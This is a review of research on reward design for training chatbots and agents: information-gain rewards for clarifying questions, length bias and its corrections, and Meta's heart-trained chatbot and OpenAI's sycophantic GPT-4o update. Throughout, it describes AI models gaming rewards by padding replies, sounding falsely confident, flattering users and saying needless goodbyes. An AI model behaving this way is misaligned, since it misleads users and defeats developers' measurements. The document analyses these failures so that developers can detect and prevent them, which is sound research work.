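The charge for turns, the obvious explanation, is too small to make every loop unprofitable. If the agent's belief falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and returns, the loop takes two turns, so the charge is 0.10 and the reward is 0.069. A fall from 0.1 to 0.01 and back brings the same charge but a reward of 0.23. With belief changes as large as those Auzina and colleagues measured, the reward for many loops would exceed the charge.

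In tests of different combinations of the reward's parts, the penalty for each turn had the largest effect of the signals added for stability. The tests measured its effect on the success rate in training, so we can't tell from them whether games would have grown longer without it.

The game also has a checkable answer, so an agent that knows the word can say it, win and stop. The curiosity-reward tutor had no comparable way to finish and could go on telling stories. And because the simulated user gives one-word replies, the agent can't coax increasingly enthusiastic evidence out of it. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that if a simulated user reveals its goal in response to generic questions, the agent tends to collect the reward without learning to ask good questions. Auzina and colleagues tested their trained agents in games with longer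 replies, but they didn't train any agent without a checkable answer or with a talkative user.

The way the algorithm assigns credit may matter at least as much. The method uses GRPO, which has the agent play the same word 16 times and compares the results. For turn $t$ of game $i$, the strength of the update is

$$\hat A_t^i = \frac{r_t^i - \text{mean}_j(r_t^j)}{\text{std}_j(r_t^j)}$$

where $j$ runs over the 16 games. Each question gets credit for the belief change that it produces itself, and none for changes at later turns. A question that lowers the belief earns zero while questions in the other games earn something, so training makes it less likely, even if a large recovery follows. To learn a loop of falls and recoveries, the agent would have to receive some reward for the fall. Subtracting the mean also cancels any payment that every game receives at a given turn, which is how the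 curiosity study's Accuracy reward paid for idle turns.

(Taken literally, the formula would cancel a constant charge per turn too. Auzina and colleagues label the charge a trajectory reward, so it probably enters through the length of the whole game.)

This explanation is an inference from the formula, and the ablations don't test it. The comparison with StarPO changes the belief reward and the turn-by-turn credit together, while keeping the per-turn penalty, the checkable answer and the short replies. It shows that the two changes together shortened games in this environment, but not which safeguards were necessary.

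A turn cost also has a justification that doesn't depend on reward hacking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the expected benefit of a question with its cost, and derives the usual information-gain reward as a special case in which questions have no cost and certainty is the only goal. A developer who rewards information gain without a turn cost is therefore assuming that the user's time has no value.

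### The agent as its own measuring instrument

The curiosity-reward study used a separate, frozen user model. In ΔBelief-RL, the probabilities come from the agent being trained, so the reward can rise because the agent asks better questions or because it interprets the answers differently. Auzina and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty after finding that it made no noticeable difference, so it did not limit how far the agent's probability estimates could drift during training.

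They did check the measurement before training. On games that DeepSeek-V3.2 had played, Qwen3's belief in the secret word rose faster in games that ended in a win. When an untrained agent drafted eight questions and asked the one that raised the belief most, it won more often. (This requires knowing the secret word, so it works only as a test.)

After training, the larger agent's belief rose more than before, and it also won more often. The smaller agent's belief followed almost the same curve as before training, although its success rate more than doubled. Neither agent's belief rose while its success stalled, which would have been the sign of reward hacking. This conclusion is fairly safe, except for the lists of guesses, because the judge was separate and the secret word could be verified.

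*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* directly tests self-measurement. Its method, CIGAsk, rewards a clarifying question by how much the user's reply helps a frozen model predict the correct answer. Li, Wu and Meng replaced the frozen model with the agent being trained and changed nothing else. On a benchmark of questions about financial tables, the answer score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.795 to 0.607. The share of ambiguous requests for which the agent asked a clarifying question fell from 87% to 23%.

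The training rewards suggest that the agent learned little with self-measurement, where the reward kept shifting, and they show no sign that it had found an easy way to inflate its own score. Its average reward rose only from 0.47 early in training to 0.53 late in training, compared with a rise from 0.62 to 0.78 with the frozen model. Each version was run only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

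*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes the added reward without using the correct answer. The reward is the average per-token increase in the log-probability of the agent's next message when the agent sees the user's reply instead of a placeholder. This gives credit to a good question even if the agent later fails the task, but it doesn't measure whether the reply changed the message for the better. In principle, an agent could raise the reward by repeating the user's words in its next message, since those words are far easier to predict when the agent can see the reply.

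Kong and colleagues limit the danger by giving the information reward less weight when the final outcomes differ clearly within a group of attempts. They report gains of 14% to 16% over GRPO-based methods. They also prove that success requires a minimum amount of information gain, but an agent can reach that minimum and still fail.

### Capping the gain and charging for length

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, count facts instead of measuring probabilities. They took complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and removed some of the goals and details. A simulated user held the missing facts and revealed one only when a question matched it. The reward for a question is

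$$R = \text{average over continuations of}\,(F_1 - \lambda L) + \alpha \min(n,\ \delta_{\max})$$

Here $n$ is the number of new facts the question brings out, $\delta_{\max}$ is the cap, and $\alpha$ is the value of a fact. The first part scores possible continuations of the conversation by how well the facts known at the end cover the user's real request ($F_1$), minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each of the $L$ further turns.

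An agent can't be rewarded twice for the same fact, so it has no loop to exploit. A cap could still reward it for spreading facts over more questions. With a cap of two facts per question, one question that brings out three facts gets $2\alpha$, while two questions that bring out two and then one get $3\alpha$. But Zhang and colleagues compare alternative questions at the same point in a conversation and never add up the immediate rewards across it. At that point, the three-fact and two-fact questions both get $2\alpha$, and the look-ahead then favours the three-fact question because it leaves less to ask.

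Before training, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model asked a question for 2.0% of requests that lacked both a goal and details. After training, it asked one for 91.2% of such requests, and the coverage score of its final answers rose from 0.38 to 0.67. It asked a question for only 5.2% of complete requests, so it had not learned to ask every time.

Without the look-ahead, the coverage score for these vague requests fell from 0.67 to 0.60, while the number of facts per question barely changed. The look-ahead includes most of the length penalty, so this test doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the cap or the penalty separately, so we can't tell whether either was necessary. They also trained on questions that another model had written in advance, so the agent had no chance to invent an exploit and be rewarded for it. Much the same was true of Amazon's film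 recommender.

They say the immediate reward encourages the agent to pack several facts into one question. This resembles the lists in Twenty Questions, but the effect was limited, as the trained agent obtained 0.87 facts per question on the vaguest requests.

A cap can also be too tight. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, trained a document-reading agent with a reward for how much each document helped a frozen model predict the answer. These gains ranged from −17 to 29. In an early attempt, Dou clipped them to between −0.5 and 0.5 and normalized them together with the final score. Only 2% of the agent's outputs were correct. Training worked with separate normalization and a cap of 50, which was too wide to affect any of the gains. CIGAsk also normalizes its two rewards separately, and it trained successfully with a fairly tight cap. This suggests that joint normalization hurt Dou's early attempt more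 than the tight cap did, although the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

Dou also found that attempts ending in a malformed answer had higher average information gain (2.97) than well-formed attempts with a wrong answer (2.10). The agent was rewarded for reading useful documents even when it never gave a usable answer.

### Asking only when the request is ambiguous

CIGAsk uses a separate bonus for the decision to ask. The agent gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for answering it without asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets no bonus for answering one directly. Unlike a per-turn penalty, the bonus is the same whether the agent asks one question or three, the maximum allowed in training.

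Li, Wu and Meng clip the information gain for each question to between −0.5 and 2.0. The gain compares the frozen model's predictions with and without the latest reply. Earlier replies appear on both sides of that comparison, so asking for the same fact again should earn almost nothing. The question also appears on both sides, so the reward doesn't count any drop in confidence that the question causes. A question that suggests the wrong year could make the frozen model less confident in the right answer, and the agent would then earn a reward when the user's correction restored that confidence. Li, Wu and Meng don't report this behaviour.

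They tested the two parts separately on the financial questions with a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Rewards added to the answer score | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The information reward by itself improved the answers while the agent continued to ask questions rarely. The agent may have asked rarely partly because normalization compares each question with the others in its group, so an average question earns no credit.

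The information reward was less harmless when combined with the bonus. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. At that rate, out of every 1,000 requests, the agent with both rewards would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, compared with 122 and 140 for the agent with the bonus alone. Adding the information reward would therefore cause about 18 more useful interruptions and 78 more unnecessary ones. The answer score still went up, but it doesn't account for the user's time, so it can't show whether the trade was worthwhile.

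These results come from single runs and are sensitive to the size of the bonus. Changing it from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the answer score to about 0.70. The starting model also matters. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the same training method produced an agent that asked questions about 81.3% of ambiguous requests but only 3.1% of clear ones.

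## Longer replies under learned reward models, and attempts to control length

A penalty for each turn doesn't limit how much a chatbot writes within a turn. The Twenty Questions agent, for example, packed several guesses into one question. Chatbots trained on single replies also tend to write more as training goes on. This has two known causes, which can act together: learned reward models often score long answers higher, and some training formulas weight a reply's tokens in a way that favours length. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists both as plausible reasons why such code is longer than necessary, but studies of code quality provide no direct evidence for either.

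### How a reward model comes to favour length

The bias toward longer replies starts in the comparisons used to train the reward model. Longer answers are more likely to contain the fact the user needed, so judges tend to prefer them. Length is also much easier to detect than usefulness, so the reward model learns to reward length itself slightly. Reinforcement learning then lengthens replies until they are longer than most of those the judges compared.

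Even a tiny bias can have a large effect. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the policy that earns the most writes each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.02 and the reward model adds 0.02 points for every 100 tokens. An extra 100 tokens would raise a reply's predicted chance of winning a comparison from 50% to only 50.5%. But at the optimum, they would multiply the reply's probability, relative to the original model's, by $e \approx 2.7$, and an extra 500 tokens would multiply it by 148. Training moves towards this optimum but usually stops well short of it.

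*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone and reproduced most of the improvement from training on human preferences. The result also casts doubt on the evaluations, because a judge that prefers long replies will give a chatbot higher scores just for writing more.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, found less length bias in methods that train directly on a reward model's scores than in methods that first convert the scores into pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. A likely reason is that a pair records only which reply was preferred, so a long reply that was barely better counts as much as one that was much better. SimPO, a pair-based method that adjusts for length in its formula, produced shorter replies but was still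 strongly biased towards length.

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the bias, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem came with a correct answer (171 words on average), a padded version of it (477 words) and a wrong answer (184 words). An unbiased model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded, but none of the five did. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded.

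One of the overcorrected models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, still tended to give longer replies higher scores on a broad benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.27 between length and score. It can therefore penalise padding in a maths answer and favour long replies to other prompts. Several of the experiments below use this reward model.

### How training formulas weight each token

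The second cause would operate even with a perfect reward. As in the Twenty Questions training, GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same prompt, so a reply's advantage $A_i$ is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. The original formula then divides the advantage by the reply's length $|o_i|$, so each token has a weight of $A_i / |o_i|$.

If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training pushes the model away from the short answer ten times as hard per token, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. The effect is reversed for correct answers, where training encourages short ones more strongly.

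Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this effect in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They also found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations of PPO they inspected, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. Their fix divides by a constant instead and also drops GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, standard GRPO kept lengthening the replies even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. The corrected version largely prevented this, made wrong answers much shorter and reached similar accuracy.

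The effect may be small over short runs. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened a model's wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left its correct ones at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of good and bad replies on length roughly balance in GRPO, and that length bias matters more in GSPO, a variant that treats each reply as a single unit.

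Giving every token equal weight doesn't guarantee a stable length either. *Ring-Zero* (2026) used equal weighting to train a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, and replies grew longer even on easy questions that the model got right at the first attempt. The paper attributes the growth to the weighting, because a longer reply has more tokens and so more total influence on training. Liu and colleagues' correction also gives longer replies more total influence, but according to their derivation, an unbiased update requires this. The two accounts conflict, and the growth on easy questions doesn't settle which is right.

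### Rescaling the reward instead of subtracting a penalty

The clearest example of longer replies in chat comes from Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained two Qwen3 models on real users' prompts, using the Skywork reward model. The GRPO formula they give doesn't divide by length, so the increase in reply length probably came mostly from the reward model. They compared standard GRPO with their own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, on two benchmarks where a language model judges the replies. Arena-Hard-Auto uses the judge's verdicts directly, while AlpacaEval adjusts them to estimate how often a model would win if the replies were equally long.

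| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens per reply | AlpacaEval score (length-controlled) | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Standard GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| With rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
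| With rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Standard training doubled the length of the replies. It raised the smaller model's uncorrected Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered its length-controlled score by 6, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have mistaken a decline for a large improvement. The larger model improved on both benchmarks, but by far less on the length-controlled one. With rescaling, the larger model's replies hardly grew, and it scored higher than with standard training.

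The method multiplies each reply's reward $R$ by a factor that shrinks with its length $\ell$, relative to the average length $\bar\ell$ of the group:

$$\hat R = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

The more common approach subtracts a penalty, as in $\hat R = R - \lambda\,\ell/\bar\ell$. If the average reply has 1,000 tokens, $\alpha$ is 0.33 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, both formulas reduce the reward of a perfect reply of average length from 1 to 0.75.

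| Reply | Quality | Tokens | After subtraction | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Weak | 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Nearly empty | 0.2 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

After subtraction, the nearly empty reply scores higher than the weak one. On a hard prompt, where the model rarely writes anything better than the weak reply, training would teach it to write almost nothing. Rescaling keeps the weak reply ahead because it takes little away from a low reward. In Li and colleagues' experiments, subtraction shortened replies quickly and damaged quality at every penalty weight they tried.

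Rescaling can still reward trading quality for brevity, although they write that it removes this shortcut. With the same $\alpha$, a 1,000-token reply of quality 0.9 earns 0.68, while a 100-token reply of quality 0.75 earns 0.73. The formula also needs rewards that are never negative. A reward of −2 becomes −1.5 at average length and −1.2 at twice that length, so longer bad replies would score higher. Li and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a reference reply's score from the reward model's score and converting the difference to a probability with $\sigma$.

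They set $\alpha$ to 0.33 for maths and code but only 0.00133 for chat. At that value, a reply of twice the average length loses 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. This can still matter because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards in a group. Early in training, a reply that beats the reference by one point gets 0.73 and one that equals it gets 0.50, so length makes practically no difference. If two replies later beat the reference by six and seven points, their rewards are 0.9975 and 0.9991, and the gap of 0.0016 is about the same size as the penalty for doubling the length. This fits the chat runs, where replies first grew and later shrank.

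### Correcting the reward model during training

A developer can also repair the reward model instead of adjusting its scores. The Chinese company MiniMax tried this with MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model it released in 2025. For tasks that no rule could check, a second language model served as the reward model by comparing each answer with a reference answer. It rated longer answers higher regardless of how good the reasoning was. MiniMax varied the lengths in the reward model's training data, added examples designed to expose the bias and refined the model's architecture. These changes looked adequate in earlier tests but often failed to prevent the bias once reinforcement learning began.

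MiniMax then monitored the training and recalibrated the reward model immediately if answers grew longer without solving more tasks or reasoning more deeply. Monitoring shows which kinds of long answer the policy actually produces, including any that the developers did not anticipate when they made the earlier repairs.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) measured the effect of updating a reward during training. The reward is a small classifier that distinguishes model replies from good example replies, using eight features that include length. The fitted classifier tended to score longer replies higher. When it was frozen, the model's average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the examples averaged only 532. By the end, the classifier usually scored the model's replies higher than the examples.

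When the researchers kept retraining the classifier on the model's latest replies, the average reply length stayed near 648 tokens. The resulting model beat the original in 85.8% of decided comparisons, against 58.1% with the frozen classifier. But a frozen classifier without the length feature reached 83.7%, so leaving length out worked almost as well. Developers can do this only if they can list the features. A large reward model has no length input to delete and can infer length from the text.

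### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

The main objection to all such repairs is that once the developer prevents a policy from raising its reward through length, the policy may exploit another flaw. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call this bias substitution and demonstrate it by subtracting a length penalty from the reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the same Skywork reward model and a penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens, with four training runs at each setting.

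| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per reply | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only this and reply length would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

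A length penalty probably also makes a chatbot sound more confident, because phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" add tokens. Reward models already tend to score them lower. Fein and colleagues found that the five reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed doubt.

This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy. The penalty was severe, since saving 34 tokens was worth 2.7 points, and on the usual scale for reward models a response with that lead wins 94% of comparisons. The model may have lost accuracy because the penalty outweighed the reward for being right, without any new bias. Lamparth and colleagues call it overcorrection when a penalty lowers quality without shifting the policy to another bias. They class this case as substitution because confidence also rose, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the accuracy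 loss each process caused.

The experiment also used subtraction, the form that Li and colleagues found harmful, so it doesn't show that rescaling has the same effect. But Li and colleagues' two chat benchmarks don't measure stated confidence or factual accuracy, so their models could have changed in the same way without much effect on the published scores.

A length penalty could also favour flattery, because disagreeing with a user takes more explanation than agreeing. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In their own training experiment, however, they found no significant change in how readily the model gave in to users.

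They also retested a published correction by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts that trend. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares replies to the same prompt, and in that comparison all four of the modern reward models now gave shorter replies higher rewards. In three of them, the length bias was stronger than before the correction.

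A theorem in the paper shows more generally that no score computed on a fixed collection of replies can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality, even if the score includes the true reward. The proof keeps the collection and the reward model the same and shows that changing only the chatbot that training starts from can change the outcome. Evaluating the trained chatbot's replies and tracking features besides length does distinguish the cases. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all of this evidence. Twelve had evidence of an improvement in the trained model but none about whether other biases had grown.

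### Letting quality set the direction

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, propose a more limited role for length. Their method first computes each reply's advantage from quality alone. It then adds a bonus only to replies that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of the positive group:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda_g h_i, \qquad 0 \le h_i \le 1$$

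Here $h_i$ increases as the reply gets shorter, up to a cap, and $\lambda_g$ sets the size of the bonus for the group. The bonus is larger when the good replies are close in quality and smaller when one is clearly better.

For example, four replies might have advantages of 0.6, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.8, and lengths of 1,400, 600, 300 and 900 tokens. The two good replies average 1,000 tokens. If the 600-token reply gets a bonus of 0.16 for being shorter than that average, its advantage rises to 0.66, above the longer good reply's 0.6. The 300-token reply is the shortest but gets no bonus, because its quality was below average. Training still encourages both good replies and discourages both bad ones.

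Rescaling gives no such guarantee. When Weng and colleagues applied it to stored replies, it reversed the direction of 11.7% of updates on average across three sources of graded rewards. After they converted the same rewards to pass or fail, it reversed only 0.3%. Graded rewards are more vulnerable because they often separate good and bad replies by a narrow margin, which a length adjustment can exceed.

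They then trained a Qwen3-4B model with each method, at settings that made replies about a third shorter than training on quality alone. Their method achieved 102% of the improvement from quality-only training, and rescaling achieved 75.5%. Cancelling the reversed updates in the rescaling run raised rescaling's figure to 86.8%, which is good evidence that the reversals caused part of the loss. On a larger model, their method achieved 98.4% and rescaling 70.2%.

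The comparison is weaker evidence against rescaling than it seems. Weng and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.3, more than 200 times Li and colleagues' setting for chat, and didn't divide by the spread of the rewards, the step that makes a tiny $\alpha$ effective. Their task was also different. Quality-only training had lengthened their 4B model's replies by just 11%, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens, and both methods then cut them to about 2,800, well below the original length. Li and colleagues mainly prevented growth, which is probably easier to do without losing quality.

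Weng and colleagues' rule also preserves the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model gives a padded reply a positive advantage, training still encourages that reply, though less strongly than a shorter one. The rule doesn't prevent bias substitution either, because among the good replies, a short, confident one can still end up favored over a longer one that admits doubt.

### Telling useful length from padding

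Longer replies can be an improvement when the extra length adds useful information, such as a missing step in a proof, a warning about a medicine or an honest statement of doubt. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), replies to legal and financial questions grew during training from roughly 2,000 tokens to 4,900 with every automatic grader the researchers tried. They say their data can't distinguish useful detail from padding or exploitation of the reward.

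A study can separate them by holding the content fixed. Fein and colleagues did this for reward models by padding maths answers with 300 extra words that add nothing to the solution. For ordinary comparisons, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures how often a judge agrees with the known correct choice when that choice is the longer reply, and subtracts how often it agrees when that choice is the shorter one. A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second has a length bias of 20 points.

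A length-controlled score is a good first test for a trained chatbot. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's agreement with a ranking based on users' votes from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjustment removes the average advantage of long replies but doesn't show which replies needed to be long. Testing on easy questions helps show this. If a model already answered a question correctly in 200 tokens and now takes 600, as happened with Ring-Zero's growing replies, the extra words are unlikely to add much.

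Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a length correction on at least two chatbots from different model families, and reporting confidence, flattery and correctness along with length. Their trivia result shows why correctness needs to be measured separately from a judge's overall preference. For a tutoring chatbot, a researcher could give some students the full explanation and others a version with the repetition removed, then test both groups on the material.

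## Two products trained on users' reactions: Meta AI's hearts and ChatGPT's thumbs

Developers know to check a reward model for length bias. Meta did so in 2025 when it trained its chatbot, Meta AI, to earn heart reactions from users. Replies stayed about as long as before, but the chatbot started saying goodbye too often. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the chatbot that differed only in how strongly training rewarded hearts. In spring 2025, OpenAI had problems with a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and it withdrew the update within days. OpenAI has not published a comparison like Meta's, so the cause of its problems is much less certain.

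### Predicting a heart

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about one reply in 1,000. Han and colleagues considered other signals, such as thumbs-ups and whether the user came back the next day, but chose hearts because Meta collects plenty of them, they are clearly positive, and they correlate with retention, meaning that a new user is still active 8 to 14 days after the first day.

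The link between hearts and retention is weak. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, but 10 percentage points is about 100 times the usual share of hearts. The largest increase that Meta achieved by training was about 0.03 points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, an increase of that size would raise the odds of staying by only roughly 0.02% at the same rate.

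The reward model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that reads up to ten turns of a conversation and estimates the probability that the latest reply will get a heart. Han and colleagues trained it on a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, a far higher share than in actual use. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with those versions' results in live tests.

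The reward model predicted hearts well, but hearts miss much of what makes a reply good. The model barely distinguished true replies from false ones, and it gave justified refusals lower scores because people rarely heart a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped with the refusals, so Han and colleagues used a separate safety reward to handle them.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three rewards: helpfulness (weight 0.7), safety (0.3) and hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). For each prompt the chatbot wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the best one, subject to a KL penalty. Each reward model scored replies only to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward didn't directly penalize a needless goodbye on the hearts prompts. It could discourage needless goodbyes there only through what the chatbot learned from other prompts.

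### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
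| Change in reply length | – | +1% | −2% |

The 95% confidence interval for the larger gain in hearts, 28%, runs from about 19% to 37%. For the smaller gain, 9.7%, it runs from 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to each version, so a few users who give many hearts could make the true uncertainty wider. The 28% gain is clearly above zero, but the 9.7% gain might be close to zero.

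Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret, because adding the same number to every score would change them without changing which reply scores higher. In points, the drops are 0.07 and 0.25. On the usual scale, this means a judge would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 52% and 56% of the time, respectively.

The goodbyes come from how people use hearts. A user who has what they wanted thanks the chatbot, the chatbot says goodbye, and the user leaves a heart on that last message. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The user may have been grateful for the whole conversation, but the reward model learns to associate the heart with the farewell.

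An experiment by Han and colleagues shows why this is easy to miss. Reward models usually learn from two replies to the same message, while hearts come from separate conversations. To test whether this difference mattered, they took a public dataset of paired replies, kept one reply from each pair at random, and trained a reward model on the replies they kept. Its accuracy fell by only 3%. But each message was equally likely to keep its good or its bad reply, so the label didn't depend on the message. Hearts depend heavily on the situation, since people give them when a conversation is ending well, and the experiment couldn't have detected the problem this causes.

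Meta's training also didn't penalize the chatbot for ending a conversation. Meta scored each reply separately, so a goodbye received its full score even if it prevented ten more useful exchanges. In the curiosity study, the tutor received its Accuracy reward at every turn, so a longer lesson earned more total reward.

In one example, a user greets the chatbot, which replies that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. In another, from the version with the highest weight, a user types gibberish several times and gets a farewell each time. Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the original did. These results suggest that conversations got shorter, but Han and colleagues don't report the number of turns.

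The goodbyes probably account for few of the extra hearts. At the higher weight, an additional 2% or so of replies contained "bye". If each of those was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart, they would raise the total by about 2%, while the actual gain was 28%. Counting the word "bye" misses farewells such as "Have a wonderful day!", so goodbyes may account for more of the gain than this estimate suggests. Most of it more likely came from a change of tone. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual company.

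The falling helpfulness score suggests that the cheerfulness may have been reward hacking too. But that score comes from a model of expert annotators' preferences, and Han and colleagues started the project because they doubted that annotators represent users. A user who wants company might reasonably prefer the warmer reply. Retention in the live test could have helped settle the question, but Han and colleagues don't report it. Saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello is a much clearer case of reward hacking, since hardly anyone would want that reply.

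### Smaller weights, or hearts only for helpful replies

As a remedy, Han and colleagues tried several weights and chose the moderate one, which kept most of the helpfulness but was less effective at reducing the goodbyes. Lowering the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 eliminated about two-thirds of the extra hearts but only about two-fifths of the extra replies containing "bye". Follow-up questions had halved at either weight.

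They report no visible reward hacking at the lower weight, because that version didn't repeat its farewells turn after turn. But they call the goodbye in reply to a greeting "reward-hacky", and it appears among their comparisons of the original with the lower-weight version. Whether a weight passes therefore depends on how bad the behaviour has to be to count as reward hacking.

Their other proposal, which they haven't tested, is to reward hearts only where the helpfulness score is high. One way to write it is

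$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} P(\text{heart} \mid x, y) & \text{if } H(x,y) \ge h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $H$ is the helpfulness score of reply $y$ to conversation $x$, and $h$ is a minimum that the developer sets. If a user says good night, a goodbye is a helpful reply and can earn the reward. If the user has just said hello, the goodbye should fall below the minimum and earn nothing.

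This differs from a weighted sum mainly when every reply is poor. After a line of gibberish, all four candidate replies might have similarly low helpfulness scores, so the heart score would decide between them in a sum. With a minimum, none of them would earn credit for predicted hearts. The rule would also apply both scores to the same reply, whereas Meta used a separate set of prompts for each. It wouldn't limit cheerfulness or flattery in replies that the helpfulness model rates highly, and a policy could still exploit that model's mistakes.

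### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025, and OpenAI updated it every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that engineers test many small changes separately, combine the ones that look good into one model, and evaluate that model before release. The April update combined new ways of using user feedback, changes to the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

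OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

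In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on May 2, it said that a combination of changes had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable replies, had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't describe the primary signal or say how much weight each signal had.

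Adding a reward can weaken an existing one even if the existing reward's weight stays the same. In Meta's experiment, the weight on helpfulness was 0.7 in all three versions. But as the weight on hearts rose from 0 to 0.3, helpfulness fell from 70% of the total weight to 54%, and the helpfulness score dropped.

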